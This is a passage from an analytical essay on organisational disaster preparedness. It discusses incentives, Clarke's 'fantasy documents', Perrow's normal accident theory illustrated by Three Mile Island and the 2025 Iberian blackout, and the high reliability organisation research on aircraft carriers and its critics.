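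Managers may have even less to lose. Econbrowser's *Toxic assets and toxic oil* quotes the economist Ed Dolan, who observed that traders, engineers and analysts may take risks in the hope of bonuses when the worst they expect is to lose their jobs. He saw this in both the 2008 financial crisis and BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Predictable surprises

The business school professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a disaster a predictable surprise when leaders had all the information they needed to see it coming but failed to act effectively. Irons lists four signs of a predictable surprise. Leaders know the problem exists and will not solve itself, and people in the organisation can see it getting worse. Fixing it costs a good deal now and brings no immediate benefit. People tend to leave a working arrangement alone, while a minority who profit from it resist change.

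Katrina shows most of these signs. For example, the danger was visibly growing because the land that sheltered the city was disappearing. One local levee manager estimated that the Gulf of Mexico was in effect about 20 miles closer than it had been in 1965.

Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with Turner's inquiry reports. The problem is smaller for New Orleans, because FEMA's 2001 list contained only three dangers and two of them struck within five years. Warnings of pandemics are vaguer. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) describes an exercise that Watkins ran at Harvard in 2002, which correctly predicted a shortage of masks. But as the writer Margaret Heffernan told Harford, nobody could have known which disease would come, or when, or where.

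A government can still buy masks without knowing those things, as California did. In 2006 its governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, announced a stockpile that would include 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. His successor, Jerry Brown, cut the funding after a recession, and by the time Covid-19 arrived the stockpile was gone. The cut would have looked like a sensible saving in any year without a pandemic.

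### Plans that only reassure

Incentives can also produce plans that would not work. Regulators, courts and neighbours want proof that a dangerous operation is under control, and an organisation may have to provide it even if it doesn't know how to cope. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the resulting plans "fantasy documents". They set out more than anyone could deliver, and they reassure people but are little use in an emergency.

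Clarke began to think about such plans after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. In the University of Chicago Press's *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls visiting the library in Valdez, the small town where the oil pipeline ends. He found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

The oil industry had its own plans and claimed it could deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels. It predicted that for every 4,000 barrels spilled, crews would skim 1,000 from the water and recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, which is more than 60% of the oil. Clarke would count 20% as a success, and in 2010 he said no response on open water had ever achieved it. He found that the planners had taken their assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleaning up is possible, and applied them to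 large spills with little change.

His 1999 book *Mission Improbable* describes similar reasoning in the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. Electricity companies often deal with storms, and they modelled their plans for a nuclear accident on their plans for natural disasters. Guillén (2001) explains in a review of the book that moving hundreds of thousands of people out of a crowded area takes a long time even if nobody panics. Emergency workers may also leave their posts to look after their own families. Shoreham never entered commercial service, so no accident tested the plan.

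Clarke's third main case is civil defence against nuclear war. The US Postal Service's plan set out lines of command, replacements for staff who died and available transport. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

In all these cases, planners treated a disaster they did not understand as a larger version of one they did. Knight thought people make uncertainty manageable by grouping similar cases together. The planners Clarke describes claimed to have done this, but they had grouped dissimilar cases, which allowed them to present an unknown danger as an acceptable risk. Clarke attributes this to more than scheming executives, since regulators, consultants, courts and protest groups all helped to shape the plans.

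Guillén complains that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents do any harm. In some parts of the book they seem to have no effect on daily work, but near the end they make people less watchful and weaken prevention. Guillén suspects they do harm but wants better evidence. The question matters because a useless plan wastes only the time spent writing it, while a plan that people believe in may lead them to cut spending on prevention.

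Clarke also discusses disasters in which realistic planning helped, so the practical difficulty is telling a good plan from a fantasy beforehand. It helps to ask where the plan's figures come from and whether anyone has tried the plan on a realistic scale. A rehearsal is not enough if nobody acts on the results. Britain rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in a 2016 exercise called Cygnus. Ian Boyd, a government scientific adviser at the time, later wrote that officials had learnt what would help but had not necessarily put it into practice. America's National Response Plan of 2004 had a section for catastrophes, but according to Irons the secretary of homeland security did not activate that section during Hurricane Katrina.

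### Asteroids and the year 2000

In The New Republic, Posner wrote that a democratic government, and perhaps any government, cannot anticipate novel threats and act effectively against them. Work on asteroids is a good counterexample. In 2005 he complained that NASA spent only $4 million a year, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping dangerous asteroids, and that it might need another decade to finish. By 2011 NASA had announced that astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

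A modified version of the incentive explanation can fit this. Mapping asteroids was cheap enough that no politician had to give up much for it. It also produced results within a term of office, because astronomers could report each year how many more they had found.

Governments and companies spent far more on year-2000 software repairs in the late 1990s. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the new year as 1900. Nobody had ever lived through such a failure, so the learning explanation has difficulty accounting for the spending. The argument about horizons fits it well, because the date was fixed and only a few years away, and most organisations stood to suffer from faults in their own computers. Blackman (2010), in *Posner is Correct*, quotes Posner's observation that certainty about timing is rare, and that people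 put off preparing for unlikely disasters because these are unlikely to happen soon.

Few serious failures followed, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented more or experts had exaggerated the danger. Officials who prepare successfully for a catastrophe can expect the same argument, which gives them another reason to spend the money on something else.

Clarke's argument is also consistent with these cases. Programmers could set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke, and astronomers could check an asteroid's predicted path against where it later appeared. Shoreham's planners had no comparable way to find out that they were wrong.

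Vaccine research is harder to explain by incentives, because nobody knew when the next pandemic would come. As Harford describes, governments, philanthropists and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations about four years before Covid-19 to speed up vaccine development. In October 2019 it was already paying for adaptable vaccine technology to use against an unknown "Disease X". However, the coalition was founded after the Ebola epidemic, when the danger was still fresh in people's minds, and some of its money came from donors who did not have to win elections.

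## The view that some accidents cannot be avoided

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised in 1999) that organisations using certain technologies would still have disasters even if they had absorbed every lesson from their past and their managers stood to gain from spending whatever safety required. By "normal" he meant that the accidents follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Piccard's *Book Review Normal Accidents* (2011) quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

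Any large plant has something wrong with it at any moment, such as a blown fuse or a sticking valve. Engineers accept this and provide backups, so that no single fault matters much. Perrow claimed that in some systems small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat the backups too. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains that when a system has millions of interacting parts, some billion-to-one coincidences become almost inevitable.

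A plant with only 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 41 billion sets of four, too many for any design team to check. If each set of four had, on average, a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of failing together and causing a disaster, the plant's yearly risk would be about 4%.

Perrow gave reasons to expect these accidents, but no way to calculate how often they would happen. If the average chance in the calculation above were a thousand times smaller, the plant would have such a disaster about once in 24,000 years. The disaster would still be bound to happen eventually if the plant kept running, but the plant would have closed long before then. A fleet of 400 such plants would have one about every 60 years. There was also too little operating experience to estimate the rate. According to Piccard, the nuclear industry had accumulated about 500 reactor-years of operation by 1979,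 but fewer than 35 of those were with reactors as large as the one at Three Mile Island.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow identified the systems at risk by two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. It tends to be high where unrelated equipment is close together, where operators have to infer conditions from indirect readings, and where nobody fully understands the process. Designing for efficiency often increases it. A heat exchanger that uses waste heat from one part of a plant to warm another saves fuel, but its failure disrupts both parts, and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. When a machine on an assembly line breaks down, for example, the disruption passes to the next machine, and the cause is easy to see.

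Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A chemical reaction, for example, runs at its own pace and in a fixed order, and staff usually cannot leave a half-finished batch until the next day. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, use a substitute or improvise.

A system can have either property without the other. A post office is linear and loosely coupled, because a late sack of mail delays some letters and clerks can catch up. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. Engineers know fairly well how dams fail, but nobody can stop the water once one does. Universities and research firms are complex but loosely coupled. A change to one course may upset timetables and laboratory work in ways nobody predicted, but people have weeks to sort it out. Nuclear reactors and many chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow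 expected normal accidents mainly in systems like these.

He thought only some of their accidents were of this kind. In what he called a component failure accident, one part fails and causes further failures in a sequence that engineers had anticipated. A normal accident happens only when several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor properly trained operators expected.

### Three Mile Island

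Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Water in a sealed primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to a secondary loop, which made steam for the turbine. Four things went wrong within the first thirteen seconds of the accident.

| What went wrong | Why it was minor by itself | Why the operators missed or misread it |
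|---|---|---|
| The main pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water leaked from a seal and set off a false signal | Emergency pumps started automatically | They could see that the emergency pumps were running |
| Valves on the emergency pumps' pipes were shut, because a maintenance crew had left them that way two days earlier | Someone had only to open them | A repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have warned them |
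| A relief valve on the primary loop opened to lower the pressure, as it should, and then stuck open | Operators could shut a second valve behind it | They had no reason to think it was open |
| The light for the relief valve went to "closed" although the valve was open | A misleading light does no harm if the valve works | The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close |

The reactor had shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat. Operators found the closed valves after eight minutes. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of cooling water, a third of the total.

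No instrument measured the water level in the reactor directly, so the operators judged it from the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water below and steam above. The steam absorbs shocks that could otherwise burst pipes, and their procedures told them never to let the tank fill with water. Emergency pumps were now forcing cold water into the reactor, and the instruments indicated that the pressuriser was filling, so the operators cut back the emergency water. This would have been sensible if the relief valve had been shut, as they believed, but it was open. They were depriving an overheating core of water, and part of the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel later exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

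Piccard's account of Perrow explains why people in this position don't reconsider. An operator facing ambiguous readings makes a tentative guess and acts on it. If the first results fit, he forgets it was a guess, and later readings that contradict it puzzle him instead of showing him he was wrong. Perrow concluded that when investigators blame most of an industry's accidents on its operators, the operators may have an impossible job.

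If he was right, better learning would not help much. Downer argues that normal accidents are unlikely to recur and teach engineers little, because the next one will involve a different combination of faults. (He contrasts them with what he calls epistemic accidents, which result from well-founded engineering beliefs that turn out to be false.)

### Who should be in control

At Three Mile Island the operators made the accident worse by doing what their procedures required. Perrow thought that one obvious response, giving operators more freedom to use their judgement, would create a different danger.

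In a complex system, engineers cannot write procedures for combinations of faults they have not imagined, so operators must be free to work out what is happening and depart from the rules. But in a tightly coupled system, one operator's change can affect the rest of the plant within seconds, before anyone can discuss it. Staff therefore need to follow procedures that someone with a view of the whole plant has worked out beforehand. A dam can rely on central control, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear power station needs central control and local freedom at once. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both, so a station that favoured one would be badly run in the other respect.

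A plant could try to compromise by letting operators break the rules only in an emergency that the rules do not cover. But the operators would have to recognise such an emergency, and those at Three Mile Island could not. Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more hopeful, and think some crews can switch between following the rules and breaking them.

### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

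Because Perrow doubted that better management could remove the danger, he asked which technologies were worth having at all. He compared each one's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it, and sorted them into three groups:

- Society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because they could cause enormous harm and he thought the alternatives cheap enough.
- It should restrict some marine transport and DNA research, which are risky but hard to replace or very beneficial.
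- It should tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

The sorting depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. Perrow was concerned with accidents, so he left out the harm that coal and oil do in normal use through air pollution and climate change. Counting that harm weakens the case for giving up nuclear power. His tolerant view of chemical plants also looked worse within months. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that, by Piccard's figures, killed 2,000 people immediately and perhaps 8,000 later.

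Perrow also accepted that designers can sometimes make a system simpler, and gave air traffic control as an example. Normal accidents are therefore unavoidable only while a system's design stays the same. He thought reactors could be made somewhat more tolerant of errors, but the fuel in any reactor keeps producing heat for days after shutdown.

In a later book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that if nobody can prevent every disaster, society should limit the damage disasters can do. He proposed storing smaller amounts of dangerous material in any one place and letting fewer people settle where floods or storms are likely.

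The gas depot from the earlier example shows what this can achieve. Without inspections, it had a 1 in 200 chance each year of an explosion costing £200 million. Suppose the company splits it into two distant depots, each with the same 1 in 200 chance of an explosion, but one that would cost only £100 million. The expected loss is still £1 million a year, and the chance of at least one explosion nearly doubles. But the chance of losing £200 million in one year falls to 1 in 40,000 if the two depots fail independently. Splitting is worthwhile if one very large loss is worse than two losses half its size, for example because the large one would ruin a town or bankrupt a company. Storing less gas altogether would also reduce the expected loss.

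### Objections to the theory

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has been one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory's main concepts are ill-defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that policymakers can do little with it.

The first complaint is hard to answer. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, and researchers still have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. He suggested that perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in systems prone to normal accidents, compared with 99% elsewhere, but nobody has a method for counting them. A researcher can therefore decide that a system was complex after it has had a puzzling accident. It is just as hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. For example, Scott Sagan's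 study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons can be read as evidence that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked.

Perrow's own estimates support Hopkins on the number of accidents. American nuclear plants reported about 3,000 safety events a year. Perrow thought that about 10% of these were accidents rather than smaller incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10% of the accidents were normal accidents. That makes 15 to 30 normal accidents a year, nearly all harmless to anyone outside the plant. His defenders can fairly reply that he never claimed to explain most accidents, and that even one normal accident in a reactor near a city could be a catastrophe. But this reply also means that normal accidents cannot be the main reason why organisations are unprepared for pandemics, floods and most other disasters.

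Hopkins's advice to industry suggests another disagreement with Perrow. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, Hopkins tells oil and gas companies to find the "obvious precursors to catastrophe" and eliminate them, with senior managers leading the effort. This advice is useful only if disasters give readable warnings. It is consistent with Turner's finding that disasters usually follow a long run of ignored warnings.

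Downer replies that before an accident, nothing distinguishes the fault that will matter from countless others that won't. This hindsight problem also affects Turner's evidence. Piccard describes a 1980 incident that supports Downer's point. At the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York, a light indicated high water in the drainage pits, and for several days the staff assumed the light was faulty. It was working, and 100,000 gallons had collected in the building. The operators at Three Mile Island had made the opposite mistake of trusting a misleading light, and neither group could easily have known whether its light was right.

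But some warnings are much more specific than a doubtful indicator light. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not receive them. A single instruction about the relief valve and the emergency water might have saved the core, even though nobody could have predicted the combination of the leaking seal, the closed valves and the repair tag.

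### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its findings in March 2026. The blackout is a good test of Perrow's theory because an electricity grid is tightly coupled and the panel examined this failure in great detail.

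The problem was excessive voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows along them.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the sequence from the panel's report. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines inside Spain, eleven of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), but this also left less power flowing on each line and raised the voltage. During the swings, they had also disconnected some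 shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was then too low. Operators could only reconnect these by hand, and they did not have time to do so.

Just after 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to prevent damage, which cut off several plants. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Twenty-seven seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, the last link to France went down.

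Much of this fits Perrow's description. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes and calls it the first of its kind. Attempts to fix one problem contributed to the next. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not monitor, were also switching themselves off. The automatic emergency plans worked as intended but did not help, because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, had an obvious interest in its conclusion (2025) that events had gone far beyond the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component.

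The case for a known weakness is at least as strong. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, above the usual European limit of 420. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, which left almost no margin. Several large conventional power stations often absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and paid no penalty. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. These weaknesses were easier to find than the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, because the limits were in published rules and engineers could have checked the settings on any ordinary day.

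The remedies were familiar too. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that controlling voltage was "something we've been able to do for decades", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026). The panel's simulations indicated that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Providing that capacity did not require foreseeing the exact sequence of events, just as warning operators about a relief valve did not require foreseeing the repair tag.

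The blackout therefore resulted from an unforeseen combination of weaknesses that people could have found and corrected one by one. Perrow's theory accounts well for its speed and for the failure of the emergency plans, but the blackout offers little support for his stronger claim that such accidents are unavoidable. Some doubt remains about how it began because missing records prevented the panel from establishing why some plants disconnected early on, as ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* explains.

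Incentives may better explain why the weaknesses lasted. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that the procedure for controlling voltage dated from 2000. Red Eléctrica accuses the regulator, the CNMC, of failing to update it in time. The CNMC denies this and says the existing means of control were sufficient. It revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, to let renewable plants help control voltage. Industry bodies quoted by pv Europe say the plants had not legally been allowed to do so before.

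The CNMC has since opened cases against many companies, including Red Eléctrica. *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (González, 2026) quotes the regulator's finding that some of the suspected breaches had lasted "for extended periods". The regulator adds, however, that this does not make the companies responsible for the blackout. In October 2026, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026) reported that the CNMC expected to close about fifty of the cases in March 2027 and Red Eléctrica's last.

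## The view that organisations can be made highly reliable

In 1984, the year Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* identifies them as Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the Marine Corps, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. They chose air traffic control, the electricity grid run by Pacific Gas & Electric in California, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They called organisations like these high reliability organisations. Perrow had concentrated on failures, whereas the Berkeley researchers wanted to know how these managers and crews had coped so far.

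### What the researchers saw on the carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on many weeks of watching crews and talking to people of every rank on two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. The team followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. One officer told them to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where planes land and take off at half the usual interval, crews refuel them with the engines running, and most of the staff are about 20 years old.

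Staff turnover was also high, with almost the whole crew replaced every forty months or so and about half the officers every year. Rochlin and colleagues came to think that this helped, although Madsen suspected that turnover caused coal mines to lose the lessons of past accidents. Because new people were always arriving on a carrier, nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers kept asking why the crew did things in a certain way. Chief petty officers, who had long experience in one speciality, moved between ships and took their knowledge with them.

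Little of this knowledge was on paper. The researchers called the Navy's written guidelines a "book of historical errors", because they ruled out actions that had once ended badly but gave little help in doing the job well. Crews had to learn the rest at sea. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training in the middle of a difficult exercise. They managed it, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

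Landings show how crews caught mistakes. A hook on the aircraft catches one of several cables stretched across the deck, and an engine below deck brakes the cable. Four teams in separate compartments each set one of these engines by hand for the weight of the next plane. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened as the teams confirmed the settings, and would react at once to anything out of place. The Enterprise had recorded no aircraft lost to a wrong setting in 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings.

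### Who decides when the pace rises

The researchers had expected salutes and formal orders, and for much of the day they found them. But officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and went to a superior only when they could not agree. On deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to stop flights at once if he saw a danger. Nobody would punish him for being wrong, and his superiors often praised him in public if he was right.

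La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini later described the general pattern. People follow rank and standard procedure when work is slow, but decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill when it speeds up. For certain emergencies, everyone has a rehearsed part. In air traffic control, when a controller was busy, colleagues gathered behind him to watch for trouble and offered advice without taking over.

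This is the best reply to Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central control with local freedom, but it may not work everywhere. A sailor can see a loose tool on the deck, but the operators at Three Mile Island could not see that their relief valve was open. Stopping launches usually makes a carrier safer, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Letting the nearest person decide works best when that person can see the danger and has a safe way to stop.

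### Five habits

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed this research and moved the emphasis from how such organisations are built to how their members pay attention. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises the five habits they identified and together called collective mindfulness. The examples below come from the carrier study and from Coutu's interview with Weick in *Sense Reliability*.

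- Preoccupation with failure. Operators in a nuclear control room look into it when an automatic system responds in an unexpected way, even if nothing has gone wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify. Before workers at a nuclear plant shut down its air supply, they do not rely on the blueprints. They check for valves and pipes that someone has added since an engineer drew them.
- Sensitivity to operations. The best commanders at a wildfire are those who listen most closely to the crews fighting it.
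- Commitment to resilience, which means being able to cope with a surprise that nobody prevented. Most officers on a carrier know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
- Deference to expertise. The sailor who stops flights is an example, since he can see the deck and the captain may not. Weick and his colleagues first called this habit "underspecification of structures".

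All five depend on people admitting mistakes. When a Redstone missile went out of control during tests run by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, an engineer admitted that he might have short-circuited it. He was right, and his admission avoided an expensive redesign. Von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. A sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool, which could have destroyed a plane if it had gone into a jet engine. The sailor received a commendation, even though the report had grounded every aircraft.

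As a result, an open organisation may appear to make more errors. According to the Field Guide, Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors than others because their nurses were more willing to speak up. A fall in reported errors can therefore mean that staff are making fewer mistakes or hiding more of them.

The five habits concern attention more than power or money. The essay *High reliability organizations* points out that Weick and Sutcliffe's later handbook gives little prominence to a senior safety official who is independent of production, or to the priority top managers give to safety over profit. An engineer who notices a faint warning sign can do little about it if the managers who control the schedule need the plant to keep running.

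### What it takes

The Berkeley researchers thought that high reliability depended on certain conditions, most obviously money, and that an organisation could not achieve it just by copying a list. Aircraft carriers need spare people and months of practice at sea, and Rochlin and colleagues warned that keeping them safe had a minimum cost. They worried about budget cuts because the Navy was reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

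The public also has to be intolerant of failure. La Porte thought this degree of care was unusual and hard to sustain without outsiders who would punish lapses. Voters who barely notice spending on disaster preparedness are unlikely to apply that pressure on their own, which is one reason the nuclear industry and the American submarine fleet have set up special inspection programmes.

The remaining condition is that people understand the technology well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the organisations they studied worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this concedes most of the argument to Perrow. If engineers know nearly everything about how a system behaves, it is not interactively complex in his sense, so he would not have predicted a normal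 accident there.

They have a point about the machines, but a carrier also depends on its crew. Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably nobody in the Navy knew all the tasks involved in flying aircraft from a ship, or how each depended on the others. The crews had learned to manage that kind of complexity, but their success does not show that anyone could manage a technology that its own engineers do not understand.

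### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He credited the high reliability researchers with the plausible belief that organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" if properly designed and managed. From their work he drew a list of requirements, including leaders who put safety first, backups, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. The nuclear forces seemed a promising case for this view because they had generous budgets, strict discipline, and no history of accidental nuclear explosions.

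Sagan found a long series of close calls behind that record. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

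In another case, a precaution against false alarms created a new way to cause one. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base was still standing. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice near the base. If it had hit the base, or if one of its bombs had gone off in a nuclear explosion, headquarters might have lost both the radar and the bomber at once and concluded that an attack had started.

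Sagan also found that officers had reasons to play down such events, so the forces learned less from them than they could have. He had considered nuclear weapons a hard test for Perrow's theory, but concluded that it fitted the evidence better.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*) admired the book but complained that there was no agreed way to decide between the two readings of it. The absence of accidental nuclear explosions does little to settle the matter, for the same reason as the quiet years at the gas depot. Even if the chance of such an explosion had been 1 in 100 every year, sixty years without one would have been more likely than not. Sagan's close calls are more informative because they show how safeguards failed, though he could not say how near any of them came to disaster.

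### The 1994 exchange

La Porte, Rochlin and Perrow debated Sagan's book with him in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations operated, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. Perrow welcomed the book as an improvement on his own theory, because Sagan had added the conflicting interests of people inside organisations to the argument about complexity and coupling. La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow that the two approaches addressed different questions and need not be rivals. Sagan wanted researchers to pay more attention to politics, including who gains from safe operation and who suffers when somebody reports a mistake.

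La Porte's complaint is justified for the early fieldwork, but less so for later work. The 1987 report on carriers accepted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, and presented its own conclusions as preliminary. Weick and his colleagues later argued that, by understanding more of a complex system and loosening its coupling, mindful people reduce the dangers Perrow described. That is a claim about preventing accidents, and Sagan's cases are evidence against it.

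### Choosing organisations that had succeeded

Researchers who study only successful organisations cannot tell which practices matter. Failed organisations may also have trained constantly and praised people who reported errors, but the Berkeley project did not study them. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered subunits that may not represent the whole organisation. For example, an aircraft carrier's crew also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed about six thousand people.

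The definition of success was loose too. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when one could have happened. An airline that made 100,000 flights a year and crashed five would qualify. Dulac and colleagues argue that researchers should compare accident rates instead, and say that the rate for carrier landings is higher than for many other dangerous activities.

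Flying at sea has nevertheless become much safer. According to Flight Safety Australia, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals cover the whole Navy and are not adjusted for how much it flew. Some of the fall came from better equipment, such as the angled deck, which lets a pilot who misses the cables take off again without hitting parked aircraft.

The strongest reply to this objection comes from comparisons within the fieldwork. When the Navy cut two weeks of training, the same kind of ship with the same kind of crew became more dangerous. One case proves little, but it suggests that practice helped keep the ships safe.

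### Practice on frequent events

On a busy day, a carrier's crew set the braking engines between 600 and 1,000 times. Like the airframe manufacturers, they learned from a long record with quick results. The Enterprise had lost no aircraft to a wrong setting in 250,000 landings, so its officers could be fairly sure that the true rate of such losses was below about 1 in 80,000 landings. A nuclear operator would need 80,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to be fairly sure that its meltdown rate was below about 1 in 27,000 per reactor-year.

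High reliability research is therefore more consistent with the learning explanation than its proponents' disagreement with Perrow might suggest. It shows that people can become extremely good at dangerous work they do all the time, but leaves open whether they can prepare for something they have never encountered. Even American air traffic control, one of the project's original models, did not prevent the collision over Washington in January 2025.

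Weick argues that nuclear operators stay alert to failures they almost never see. In his account, they keep a shift uneventful by making small corrections, which gives them practice. This is plausible for faults that start small and give signs. However, Weick offers examples rather than measurements, and *Traficom's Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of his ideas, acknowledges that people find it hard to keep assuming that each day will be a bad one.

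### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that reliability and safety are different. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a worker is reliable if she does her job as her employer expects. Neither kind of reliability guarantees safety, because the specification or the job may be dangerous, as the operators' procedures at Three Mile Island turned out to be.

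The difference matters most when safety conflicts with an organisation's other aims. Before the Columbia disaster, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed for the International Space Station. Someone who worked hard to meet that date was being reliable. Dulac and colleagues also report that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it (some had backups), and that over 3,000 of these flew with waivers because engineers had not fully resolved possible problems. NASA could not wait until it understood everything, so advice to put safety first did not help managers decide which risks to accept.

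Dulac and colleagues contrast this with carriers in peacetime, where they think crews had no such conflict because officers could cancel flights in bad weather. But in their fieldwork, Rochlin and colleagues saw constant tension between safety and efficiency, and noted that carrying fewer aircraft would have removed many of the dangers on deck. Dulac and colleagues also cite the grounding of the Enterprise as evidence of how combat affects reliability. But the ship ran onto a rock off San Diego, around the time of an unusually demanding exercise, so the accident is better evidence of the effects of overloading a crew.

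Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that by "reliability" they meant avoiding serious failures, and that a sailor who halts flights is giving up output for safety. This reply settles the part of the dispute that is about the word's meaning, but it does not help an organisation whose members agree on their aims and are wrong about the danger.

Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow for classifying whole industries, when engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a particular design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some industries to be simple because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular.

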